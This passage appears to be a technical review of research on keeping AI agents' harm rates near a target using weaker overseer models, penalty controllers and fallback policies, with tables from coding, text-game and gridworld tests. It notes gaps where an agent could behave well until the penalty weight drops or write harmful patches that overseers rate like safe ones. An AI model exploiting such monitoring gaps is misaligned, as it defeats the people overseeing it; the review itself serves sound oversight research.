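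For about half of the issues, picked at random, the researchers made the high-effort patch harmful and left the other two patches unchanged. Ten overseers then rated every patch. Each overseer was a separate call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw the patch and four random files from the project. The loss was 1 if the agent chose a harmful patch and 0 otherwise. The controller had a step size of 0.3 and a floor at zero.

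With no penalty, the agent always chose the high-effort patch. It solved 29.0% of the issues, but 55.0% of its patches were harmful. An agent that always took the baseline solved 12.0% and did no harm. The step limits partly explain these low solve rates, since companies that publish scores on this benchmark usually allow their models 25 to 100 steps or more.

### Comparison with a coin flip

A user could get any harm rate between 0% and 55.0% without overseers, by flipping a weighted coin for each issue to decide between the high-effort patch and the baseline. If the coin produces a harm rate of h%, the expected solve rate in per cent is

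12.0 + 17.0 × h/55.0

The last column of the table gives this figure for a coin with the same harm rate as the method.

| Target rate | Harmful patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
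| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method beat the coin at all six targets, but by only one to four issues out of 300. A solve rate of 14.3% on 300 issues has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, which is more than twice the lead at the 5% target. This standard error overstates the uncertainty in the comparison, though, because both choose from the same patches for the same issues.

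A fairer test compares the method's lead with how much the coin's results vary by chance. The high-effort patch solved 51 more issues than the baseline did, so the choice between them matters for at least 51 issues. At a harm rate of 5.0%, the coin picks the high-effort patch 9.1% of the time, and its number of solved issues has a standard deviation of at least 2.0. The method's lead was 2.4 issues. At 21.0% harm, the lead and the smallest possible standard deviation are both about 3.5 issues. The coin would therefore match the method fairly often by chance. The six small leads together aren't much stronger evidence, because Overman and Bayati replayed the agent's choices for every target from one saved set of patches and ratings.

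The extra solved issues also came with many harmful patches. At the 5% target, the agent solved seven more issues than the baseline and chose 15 harmful patches. Some of the patches for those seven issues may themselves be harmful, because the solve rate counts any patch that passes the tests.

The published results do not include an agent that always chooses the medium patch. Such an agent would have done no harm in this test, and if it solved more than 14.3% of the issues, it would have beaten the method at the 5% target on both measures.

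### A coin that adjusts itself

Setting the coin's probability correctly requires knowing what share of high-effort patches are harmful, and the user doesn't know this. A coin that picks the high-effort patch 9.1% of the time gives 5% harm only because 55% of those patches are harmful. If 80% were harmful, the same coin would give 7.3% harm. The controller works without this figure because it adjusts to the losses it observes.

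But the controller would have this advantage without any overseers. Suppose every patch except the baseline gets a fixed penalty of 1, and the step size is 1,000 instead of 0.3. With a 5% target, one harmful patch raises the weight from 0 to 950, and each harmless one lowers it by 50. The agent then uses the baseline for the next 19 issues, returns to the high-effort patch, and keeps using it until it does harm, which takes 1.8 issues on average. The harm rate is one in 20.8, or 4.8%, and the expected solve rate is about 13.5%. If 80% of high-effort patches were harmful, the harm rate would still be just under 5%.

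This crude controller gets the same results as the coin and doesn't require the harm rate to be known in advance. The case for using ten overseers therefore depends on the extra issues solved, and there were very few of those in this test.

The same problem occurs in forecasting. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, note that a controller with a large step size cycles between extremes in this way, and call the long-run error rate on its own "a meaningless metric". They compare methods by how narrow their forecasts are at a given error rate, which corresponds to comparing solve rates at a given harm rate. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove that a forecaster can hit its target rate exactly even if every forecast includes either all possible outcomes or none.

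### How closely the harm rate followed the target

In the coding test, the harm rate was never more than 4 percentage points from the target, and for targets up to 20% it was within 3. It also stayed close to the target when Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the baseline. The update rule explains most of this, because it raises the weight for as long as there is too much harm.

The effect is visible in an earlier, simpler version of the test, which had four candidate patches with fixed utility scores and five overseers with different specialities. The top candidate was harmful in about 30% of issues. Over five runs with a 5% target, the average harm rate was 6.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points between runs. If each choice had independently had a 6.3% chance of being harmful, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4 points. The controller had cancelled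 most of the chance variation. Gui and colleagues analyse the drawbacks of this kind of correction in forecasting.

This version blocked 78.7% of the harmful patches at the 5% target while taking the baseline for 66.5% of issues. A random choice between the top candidate and the baseline would need to take the baseline 78.7% of the time to block as many. However, two of the four candidates were never harmful and were not the baseline, and choosing either of them also counted as blocking. The difference may therefore be weak evidence of the overseers' ability to recognise harm.

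At the higher targets in the main test, the agent did less harm than the user had accepted because the floor on the weight discards unused allowance. At the 20% target, the agent chose 51 harmful patches when the target allowed 60. Without the floor, a weight that started at zero would have ended at −2.7. Each harmless patch lowers the weight by at most 0.06, so the floor must have stopped it from falling on at least 45 issues. On those issues, the weight was at or near zero and the overseers had almost no influence.

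A final harm rate also leaves out when the harm occurred. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, considers an inspection team that gains the resources to correct one error before every tenth item. The team can't borrow from the future, so an early error does damage even if the final rate is 10%. To stay within such a budget throughout, a coding agent would have to take the baseline for the first nine issues. If Overman and Bayati's controller starts at zero, it does nearly the opposite, because it ignores the overseers until something goes wrong. Liu proves that a strict running budget makes forecasts less informative even for a forecaster who knows all the relevant probabilities.

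### Different models and fewer overseers

Overman and Bayati repeated the coding test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the agent and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the overseers, with three runs per setting. The harm rates for some panel sizes were as follows.

| Target rate | 1 overseer | 3 overseers | 5 overseers | 10 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 10.8% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
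| 15% | 16.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 20.1% | 19.7% | 19.4% |

The close tracking is therefore not specific to Anthropic's models. Adding overseers lowered the harm rate at every target. With one overseer instead of ten, the weight has to rise about ten times as high, and the agent does harm while it rises, so the lower harm rate is not evidence that larger panels were better at recognising harm.

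This explanation fits the results with one overseer, where the agent exceeded its allowance by between four and seven harmful patches at every target. A fixed amount of early harm would produce a similar excess at each target. At the 5% target, the excess of 6.3 patches means the weight ended at 1.9 or more on average. Multiplying the single overseer's ratings by ten, or using a larger step size, might have reduced the excess as well as ten overseers did. The results for this test give only harm rates, so they can't show whether the agent solved more issues with ten overseers than with one.

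### When harm suddenly becomes more common

A majority vote is a simpler way to combine overseers. In Overman and Bayati's version, each of the ten overseers accepts a patch if it rates it above a cut-off. The agent discards any patch that a majority rejects and chooses the remaining patch with the highest utility score. After each issue, the program recalculates the cut-off from all past data so that the overall harm rate matches the target.

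The two methods had similar harm rates when conditions were stable, but the penalty method settled 2 to 7 times faster. The researchers then raised the chance of a harmful high-effort patch from 20% to 80% after 100 issues and lowered it again after 200.

| Target and method | Issues 1–100 | Issues 101–200 | Issues 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, deviation penalty | 6.7% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| 5%, majority vote | 8.8% | 18.2% | 4.6% |
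| 10%, deviation penalty | 12.0% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| 10%, majority vote | 12.5% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| 15%, deviation penalty | 14.4% | 15.1% | 14.4% |
| 15%, majority vote | 14.9% | 22.0% | 20.2% |

The penalty method handled the jump much better, but the two methods differ both in how they combine ratings and in how they adjust to losses. A cut-off fitted to all past data reacts slowly after 100 quiet issues, whichever ratings it uses. Comparing the penalty method with a majority vote whose cut-off moved by a fixed step after each loss would have better tested whether the deviation penalty is a better way to combine ratings. The crude controller with a step size of 1,000 would also have coped with the jump.

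### Text games

The other main test used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Overman and Bayati chose two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, and ran each setting ten times for 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each option a utility score from 0 to 10. Five Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers rated the options for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and loyalty. The step size was 0.1 and the weight started at zero.

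Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the ethical violations in each option, using 13 categories such as deception and theft. The baseline was the option with the fewest violations, and an option's loss was the number of violations it had beyond that minimum. The baseline's loss was therefore always zero, even if every option in a scene involved killing someone.

In the table, one coin flip at the start of each game determines whether the whole game is played with the baseline or without a penalty. The coin's expected reward is given at the same violation rate as the method's. The largest weight is an average over the ten runs.

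| Game and target | Violation rate | Reward | Reward with coin flip | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kendrickstone*, always baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 35.0 | – |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 40.5 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 44.6 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 46.2 | 0.49 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 54.0 | – |
| *Pendragon*, always baseline | 0.0% | 250.0 | 250.0 | – |
| 5% | 6.1% | 316.2 | 287.6 | 0.89 |
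| 10% | 8.2% | 332.2 | 300.6 | 0.76 |
| 15% | 12.0% | 343.3 | 324.0 | 0.71 |
| No penalty | 30.0% | 435.0 | 435.0 | – |

The method did better than the coin in five of the six comparisons. Its best result was on *Kendrickstone* at the 15% target, where it earned as much as the agent with no penalty and committed about 40% fewer violations. If the published spreads are standard deviations across the ten runs, its lead over the coin there is about three standard errors, and its leads on *Pendragon* are at most about one and a half. These results are better evidence that the overseers help than the coding test is, although the overseers didn't help at all at the 5% target on *Kendrickstone*.

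However, the coin is a weak comparison here. To find the baseline, the program has to count the violations in every option before the agent acts, and the loss comes from the same counts. The program could therefore remove every option with more than the minimum number of violations and let the agent take the most useful one left. That would give a violation rate of zero without overseers or a controller. It might also earn more than the always-baseline agent, which picked at random when several options tied for the fewest violations. In most real uses nobody knows the losses in advance, which is why the method has overseers.

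The loss also doesn't fit the theorem as it stands. The theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, but an option can have up to 13 excess violations, and the formula in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* doesn't cap them. A single action could then raise the weight by almost 1.3 instead of 0.1. The same proof still works if 13 replaces 1 in the last part of the bound:

α + ((λ̄ − λ0)/η + 13)/n

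After 100 steps, this adds 0.12 to the permitted average. Excess violations come in whole numbers, so the share of steps with any excess can't be higher than the average excess, and the bound applies to both.

If the reported percentages are average losses and the weight had no floor, the final weight can be calculated from the update rule. On *Pendragon* at the 15% target, a rate of 12.0% after 100 steps gives an average final weight of −0.3, which would have rewarded departures from the baseline. A floor would have prevented this, but Overman and Bayati describe one only for the coding test.

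### A gridworld with seasons

The gridworld test compared an adjusted weight with a fixed weight, which the original attainable utility preservation uses. An agent crosses a grid of 120 cells inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Each year lasts 50 steps. The baseline is to stay put, and the loss is 1 whenever the agent's next cell contains any animals. The overseers are Q-values for eight auxiliary goals, one for avoiding harm to each species.

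Over five episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent with a fixed weight of 0.2 had a violation rate of 22.5%. With a target of 22.5%, the adjusted agent had a rate of 22.9% and earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one. Its violation rate also varied much less between episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3. Overman and Bayati don't report the spread of the rewards, so it is hard to tell how reliable the difference of 8 is.

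Overman and Bayati also compared the two agents on identical 70-step runs. In summer, the adjusted agent harmed 61 animals and the fixed one 88. In winter, the fixed agent once waited 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 cells, while the adjusted agent visited 36. But the adjusted agent harmed 55 animals that winter and the fixed one 19, so over the two seasons the adjusted agent harmed slightly more animals, 116 against 107. Overman and Bayati call the extra winter harm the correct trade-off because there are fewer animals in each cell. But these totals count animals, so they already reflect the lower number per cell. The controller's loss was 1 whether a cell held one animal or ten, so it gave the controller no incentive to harm fewer animals.

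Animals can also appear in the cell where the agent is standing, and staying there then has a loss of 1. The gridworld therefore doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption of a harmless baseline. The controller still tracked the 22.5% target closely, so it can work without that assumption, at least when the target is that high.

### Conditions the tests did not cover

Overman and Bayati write in their lay summary for the conference that their approach "works in practice today", but the coding test measured only harm that the researchers had planted. An accidental security hole in any of the three patches counted as harmless, so the baseline's 0% harm rate means only that nobody had tampered with it. Accidental flaws can occur in the baseline too, and overseers may find them easier or harder to notice than deliberate ones.

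Planting the harm also gave the controller a perfect label immediately after every choice. Overman and Bayati prove bounds for noisy and delayed reports, but none of these experiments delayed or withheld a label. In ordinary use, someone would have to find the harm first. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) describes a judge that missed 9 of 28 unsupported factual claims in language models' answers. The calibration counted those nine as supported, so the reported error rates were too low. A code judge that missed harmful patches would likewise give the controller labels that understated the harm.

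The harmful patches also arrived at random. No agent in the tests tried to behave well until the weight had fallen, or to find harmful patches that the overseers would rate similarly to the baseline.

Both agents in the coding tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now well behind newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Hossain and colleagues tested as judges. A stronger agent with the same overseers could write harmful patches that look more like the baseline, which would shrink the overseer margin. Stronger overseers might widen it again. In either case, the controller would probably still keep the harm rate near the target, but the number of issues solved could change substantially. Overman and Bayati ran the GPT-5.4 tests themselves, and by December 2026 no other group appears to have published a replication or critique of any of these experiments.

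## Fallbacks over many steps: when the baseline stops being safe

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* assumes a harmless baseline, which must be harmless even in states that the agent reaches only by departing from it. A designer can easily overlook those states. If an agent that manages databases always takes its default of doing nothing, the databases stay as they were, and repeated tests will reveal no harm. But the same default can be disastrous once the agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system, because some programs will still look for them in the old one. Likewise, tests in which a car always stays in its lane won't reveal the danger of stopping halfway into the next one.

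### A penalty weight that rises at the wrong time

Suppose the database agent needs two steps to move the records, one to start and one to finish. Its baseline is to stop. Stopping has zero loss before the move begins and after it ends, but a loss of 1 at every step while the records are split. Starting and finishing each have zero loss, a utility gain of 0.6 over stopping and a deviation penalty of 0.6, so the agent takes both steps at any penalty weight below 1.

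A controller with a 5% target and a step size of 0.1 has set the weight at 0.95. The agent starts the move because starting scores 0.6 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.03 higher than stopping. This harmless step lowers the weight by 0.005, but a late report of harm from an earlier job then raises it by 0.095, to 1.04. Finishing now scores 0.024 lower than stopping, so the agent stops with the records split. The resulting loss raises the weight to 1.135, which lowers the score for finishing further, and every further stop adds another 0.095 to the weight.

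| Penalty weight | Choice before the move | Choice halfway | Total loss over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | start | finish | 0 |
| Fixed at 1.2 | stop | never gets there | 0 |
| Rises from 0.95 to 1.04 after the start | start | stop | 9 |

Either weight is harmless if it stays fixed. The harm comes from becoming cautious after the move has begun, and the controller then makes it permanent, so the average loss approaches 1 instead of 5%. The bound fails because the decision rule is no longer eventually safe. If the weight stays high from the halfway point, the average loss is 1 over any number of steps.

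A better overseer can make this worse. If it recognises the danger of stopping halfway, it might rate stopping 0.1 and finishing 0.9. Finishing then gets a penalty of 0.8, even though the overseer prefers it, and the agent abandons finishing at a penalty weight of 0.75 instead of 1.

The designer could instead treat the whole move as one action, so that the agent decides once and then completes both steps whatever happens to the weight. That prevents the agent from getting stuck halfway, but also from falling back if the move goes wrong.

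### Harm that arrives after its cause

A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 22.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 12.5 metres ahead and the car can't swerve, it will hit them one second later, even if it brakes at once. The collision happens while the car is braking, so a log of actions and losses would record the harm under the fallback, even though the car's earlier speed caused it.

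*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a similar example and defines a state as irrecoverable if no safety violation has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to one.

The controller's bound for late reports still applies to harm of this kind if all harm appears within a fixed number of steps of the action that caused it and the baseline itself causes none.

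Whether the fallback is to blame depends on whether another action could still have prevented the harm. Nothing the car could have done in the last second would have saved the pedestrian, so an earlier action was at fault. In the database example, finishing the move would have prevented the harm, so stopping caused it, and no allowance for delay restores the guarantee.

### Penalising unsafe states

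A designer can do without a baseline by penalising the agent for reaching an unsafe state and relying on it to plan ahead. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, the designer specifies which states are unsafe, such as collisions, but doesn't need to know which states are irrecoverable. When planning, the agent treats an unsafe state as one it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −P at every step.

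To find a sufficient P, suppose that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Suppose also that whenever an action makes a violation unavoidable, the violation follows within H steps of that action. At best, such an action earns r_max for H steps and −P for ever after, for a total of

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Pγ^H)/(1 − γ)

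A safe action leaves the agent able to avoid violations for ever, which earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore better whenever

P > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, P must exceed the following values.

| Steps to violation H | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 1.87 |
| 25 | 0.286 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 1.73 | about 37,600 |

These numbers look small for γ = 0.99 because the agent incurs P at every step. A penalty of 0.286 per step adds up to a discounted total of 28.6.

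The table also shows that an agent with heavy discounting gives almost no weight to a disaster 100 steps away, so only an enormous penalty will deter it from taking the reward now.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, derive a similar result for a penalty that the agent pays once, on failure. In continuous time, with no randomness, a sufficient penalty is any p above

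(Rτ − V)e^(T/τ) − Rτ

Here T is the longest time failure can take to occur once it is unavoidable, and τ measures how far ahead the agent looks. R is the highest reward per second available once failure is unavoidable, and V is the lowest total reward that the best safe policy earns from any state where safety is still possible. With R = 1, V = 0 and τ = 10 seconds, the penalty must exceed 17 if T is 10 seconds, 1,474 if T is 50 seconds, and about 220,000 if T is 100 seconds.

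Both results require an upper limit on the time to failure, and some systems have none. Suppose a robot can bring a ball back to the centre of a tilting table as long as the ball is no more than 1 metre away. Beyond that point, the ball's distance past the 1-metre mark doubles every second, whatever the robot does. A ball that starts 1 millimetre past the mark takes about 10 seconds to reach 2 metres from the centre, and one that starts a thousandth of a millimetre past takes about 20. This time grows without limit as the starting point gets closer to the mark, so no finite penalty from these formulas covers every starting point. Massiani and colleagues note that smooth models of physical systems often have no upper limit on the time to failure, even when the real systems do.

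Massiani and colleagues prove that when the penalty for failure is above the threshold, the agent's best policy is also the best of all the safe policies. Raising the penalty further doesn't change that policy, because an agent that never fails never incurs the penalty. This is an important advantage over penalising deviation, where raising the weight makes the agent give up more and more harmless work.

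This advantage assumes that the agent finds the best policy. When Thomas and colleagues raised the penalty in their experiments, the agent committed fewer violations but learned its task more slowly.

The agent also needs to predict the consequences of its actions. Thomas and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent that considers a set of possible next states and plans for the worst of them. The set must always include the true next state. If at least one action still has an estimated total of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest estimate is safe. In unfamiliar states, the set may be so large that no action reaches this threshold, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

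They tested the method on four simulated robots, looking 10 steps ahead, and report performance similar to or better than that of several alternatives, with a fraction of the violations. But the guarantee doesn't cover the agent they tested, because that agent averaged over its models' predictions instead of assuming the worst. They chose averaging because planning for the worst seemed to hinder exploration.

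### Allowing for chance

When outcomes are partly random, even the safest action may lead to a violation. A large penalty then lowers the value of both safe and unsafe actions, and it favours the safe one only if that action is sufficiently less likely to lead to a violation.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes that lacks such a gap. It counts an action as safe if the best policy that follows it has a chance of failure below p, but an unsafe action only has to have at least a q chance of failure within H steps, where q is no larger than p. Their formula for the penalty divides by qγ^H − p, which is negative. With rewards between 0 and 1, no positive penalty satisfies the inequality they derived the formula from.

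Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, measure the gap explicitly. They study tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and they call a policy safe if it makes the chance of an unsafe ending as small as possible. A penalty is sufficient if it is worse than every ordinary reward and larger than

(highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter/controllability

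The diameter is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish from any state. The controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. For the formula to work, it has to be the smallest such difference between policies that aren't equally safe. (The published definition includes equally safe policies, which would make the controllability zero in any task with two equally safe routes.)

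The reasoning is similar to that behind the overseer margin. A less safe policy can gain at most the range of rewards times the diameter, and it raises the chance of incurring the penalty by at least the controllability. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and the diameter is 10, the penalty must exceed 10 when the controllability is 1, and 1,000 when it is 0.01.

Even without randomness, a small penalty can encourage failure. In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 point per step and is two steps from its goal but one step from an unsafe state. Reaching the goal would lose it 2 points, so it prefers the unsafe state unless entering that state would lose it more than 2.

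The best policy can be safe even when the penalty is smaller than Nangue Tasse and colleagues' formula gives, although they state that it never is, whatever the rewards. For example, if reaching the goal earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the agent heads for the goal even with no penalty, while the formula gives a penalty of 10 for a diameter of 10 and a controllability of 1.

Their learning algorithm estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has assigned to states so far, and treats the controllability as 1. The designer doesn't have to choose the penalty, but the agent has to enter unsafe states during training to learn to avoid them.

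### The penalty in The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a fallback that requires an agent and a person to cooperate. An already trained policy proposes each action. The agent decides whether to carry it out or ask for help, while the person simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

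The agent and the person share one objective, which subtracts a cost for asking, a cost for overseeing and a penalty for each unsafe action. Overman and Bayati assume that if a pair of policies, one for the agent and one for the person, isn't completely safe, its chance of ever causing a violation is at least η. (This η is a probability, not the controller's step size.) They then show that the best pair is completely safe, and has the lowest oversight cost of all the safe pairs, if the penalty exceeds

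(asking cost + oversight cost)/((1 − γ)η)

With an asking cost of 0.1, an oversight cost of 0.4, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the penalty must exceed 5,000. Asking and overseeing at every step has a total cost of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, so a pair can be completely safe at a total cost of at most 50. An unsafe pair has a violation probability of at least 0.01, so a penalty above 5,000 gives it an expected cost of more than 50.

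Without the margin η, a finite penalty might not be enough. Suppose that constant oversight reduces reward by 50 and prevents only a one-in-a-million accident. At a penalty of 5,000, skipping the oversight adds an expected penalty of 0.005, so the best pair skips it. The penalty would have to exceed 50 million to change that, and rarer accidents would require an even larger one.

The margin is a strong assumption if policies can be random. An agent that should ask at a dangerous point could skip the question one time in a thousand, or one time in a billion. The violation probabilities of such policies can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no single positive η is a lower bound for all of them. The assumption does hold for any finite list of policies, because the unsafe policies on the list have a smallest violation probability, which is above zero.

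The published proof also counts the penalty for a violation in full, however late the violation happens, even though the shared objective discounts it. If each unsafe pair causes a violation within T steps with probability at least η, dividing the threshold by γ^T corrects this. In the example above, the required penalty rises from 5,000 to about 13,700 for T = 100 and about 761,000 for T = 500. As in the formula of Thomas and colleagues, discounting makes the required penalty grow exponentially with the delay.

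In one experiment, Overman and Bayati took an agent trained to cross a grid and added lava to its usual route. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1, and each violation carried a penalty of 50. With these penalties and γ = 0.99, the original formula guarantees safety only if η is above 0.4. Training still reduced violations to zero, with the agent asking and the simulated person overseeing on about 28% of steps. The agent also learned to ask in advance, at a point where its usual route would later lead to the lava.

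The simulated person corrected the agent by picking a random move that didn't immediately enter lava. This method works on a grid where the agent can always step back. It wouldn't work for the speeding car, which can already be unable to stop in time when it is 12.5 metres from a pedestrian.

A second experiment used 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and smart locks, with language models playing both roles. After training, the agent asked at more than 99% of risky points and at about 4% of safe ones. However, the researchers designed the scenarios so that asking and overseeing always avoided the immediate danger. The experiment therefore tests only whether an agent can learn when to use a fallback that is assumed to be safe.

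The theory assumes only that at least one pair of policies is completely safe from the starting state. This is weaker than assuming that the baseline is harmless in every state, because states that the pair never reaches can be arbitrarily dangerous.

A penalty for failure is less suitable when the user accepts some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy within the permitted risk takes a risky action 10% of the time. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, taking it and not taking it score equally. The controller for the deviation penalty avoids this problem by moving the penalty's weight back and forth across such a threshold.

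### Checking that the backup will still work

Control engineers often have the system check, before it carries out an action, whether a backup controller could still keep it safe afterwards. If not, the system uses the backup instead. This rule doesn't involve weighing penalties.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 25 metres away, and it chooses an action once per second. Its fallback is to brake, which slows it by 5 metres per second every second.

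| Situation | Proposed action | Distance left after 1 second | Distance then needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m away | accelerate to 15 m/s | 12.5 m | 22.5 m | reject |
| 25 m away | hold 10 m/s | 15 m | 10 m | allow |
| 15 m away | hold 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | reject and brake |

The car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. If it had accelerated, it would have ended up in the same position as the car that couldn't avoid the pedestrian.

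The safety proof relies on recoverable states, which are states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. From a recoverable state, every action that passes the check leads to another recoverable state. Using the backup does too, because the backup can continue from there. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore never reaches an unsafe state, as long as its predictions are correct. The backup doesn't have to be safe in every state, because the check keeps the system out of states where it isn't.

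*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) reviews several ways of putting this idea into practice. The Simplex architecture runs an unverified, high-performance controller until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, then switches to a certified backup. A predictive safety filter can modify an action instead of rejecting it, using a model of the system to find an action that will keep the system within its limits.

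Recovery RL trains a task policy, a recovery policy, and an estimator of the discounted probability that an action will lead to a future violation. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy takes over. Nobody has to define the safe region by hand, but the estimate can be wrong.

The discount can also make the system react too late. When Thomas and colleagues tuned Recovery RL for comparison on a simulated one-legged robot, they settled on a discount factor of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3. With these settings, a violation that is certain to happen in three steps gets a value of 0.6³ = 0.216. This is below the threshold, so the recovery policy wouldn't take over until the violation was two steps away, which is too late if recovery takes longer than that.

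A designer could remove every candidate that fails the recoverability check before applying the deviation penalty. Removing candidates can't raise the baseline threshold, and the baseline then needs to be harmless only in the states the agent can still reach. In the database example, the check would prevent the agent from starting the move if its only fallback were to stop halfway. If the designer replaced that fallback with a reliable way to undo the move, the agent could start, and a sudden rise in the penalty weight would no longer cause harm.

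Making the prediction is the hard part. Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance, but an agent that sends emails or edits a company's records has no comparable formula for whether it can undo its next action.

### Reaching a goal and avoiding harm

Malaniya and colleagues also propose a backup system, the CALF-Wrapper, with a different guarantee. It combines a learned policy that earns high rewards with a fallback policy that reliably brings the system to a goal and keeps it there. The choice between them depends partly on a critic, a learned estimate of the future reward from each state.

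The wrapper stores a benchmark, which begins as the critic's value for the starting state. At each step, if the critic's value for the current state is at least ν above the benchmark, the wrapper uses the learned policy and raises the benchmark to that value. Otherwise, it uses the learned policy with a small probability ρ_t and the fallback the rest of the time. By default, it also uses the fallback whenever the system is at the goal.

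The probabilities ρ_t must have a finite sum over all time. If the critic's values also have an upper limit, and the fallback eventually brings the system to the goal from any state with probability at least 1 − ε, then so does the wrapper.

The proof depends on how often the learned policy can act. Each time the critic approves it, the benchmark rises by at least ν, which can happen only finitely many times because the benchmark has an upper limit. The number of random approvals is also finite, with probability one, because their probabilities have a finite sum. After the last approval, the fallback stays in control and takes the system to the goal.

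This can take a long time. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the critic had an upper limit of 0 and ν was 0.04. If the critic's value starts at −600, the learned policy can be approved up to 15,000 times, which is ten times the length of an episode.

In the experiments, Guarded, the mode that Malaniya and colleagues recommend, reached the goal in every trial on all four simulated tasks. The results for the underwater vehicle show how much the journey can vary. The vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone that lowers its reward. The table gives average rewards over 100 trials, with the share of trials that reached the goal in brackets.

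| Quality of learned policy | Fallback alone | Learned policy alone | Guarded wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −660 (100%) | −5,824 (5%) | −1,889 (100%) |
| Medium | −660 (100%) | −2,983 (1%) | −1,293 (100%) |
| High | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

With a good learned policy, the wrapper did better than either the learned policy or the fallback alone. With a poor one, it still reached the goal every time, but at nearly three times the cost of using only the fallback. A vehicle that passes through the contaminated zone on its way to the surface counts as a complete success in the goal-reaching rate.

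In a less cautious mode, a robot that would eventually reach its goal may not reach it in time. On a task where the robot could collect treasure before going to its goal, only 6% of this mode's 1,000-step trials ended at the goal, even with the best learned policy. The probability of a random approval was still about 47% at the last step, so the fallback had not yet taken full control.

Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent collisions or other violations. Its guarantee allows the learned policy to do anything for a finite number of steps, and one step is enough for an accident. The proof also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state the learned policy might leave the system in. That assumption is false if the learned policy can wreck the vehicle, just as the assumption of a harmless baseline is false for the half-moved database.

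## Choosing a baseline by hand

A designer who chooses a baseline by hand often starts from an idea such as "leave things as they were" or "do nothing". Researchers who study side effects have examined these ideas closely, because a penalty for changing the world needs a reference point, the state of the world that counts as no change. They have mainly used three:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began work.
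- The inaction state is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction state is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now but did nothing at this step.

Stepwise inaction is the only one of these baselines that always gives the agent an action with no penalty, which is to do nothing now. The other baselines may describe a world that the agent can no longer reach, in which case every available action, including doing nothing, can have a positive penalty.

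### A blocked pallet and a broken vase

In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, a pallet is moving towards a person. The agent can reach its goal without touching the pallet. But if the penalty measures change from the starting state, the pallet's arrival counts as a change, so the agent has a reason to block it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar world, a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. When the penalty measured change from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt.

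An inaction baseline avoids this problem, since the pallet and the sushi would also have arrived if the agent had never acted. It fails in another environment, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. The agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

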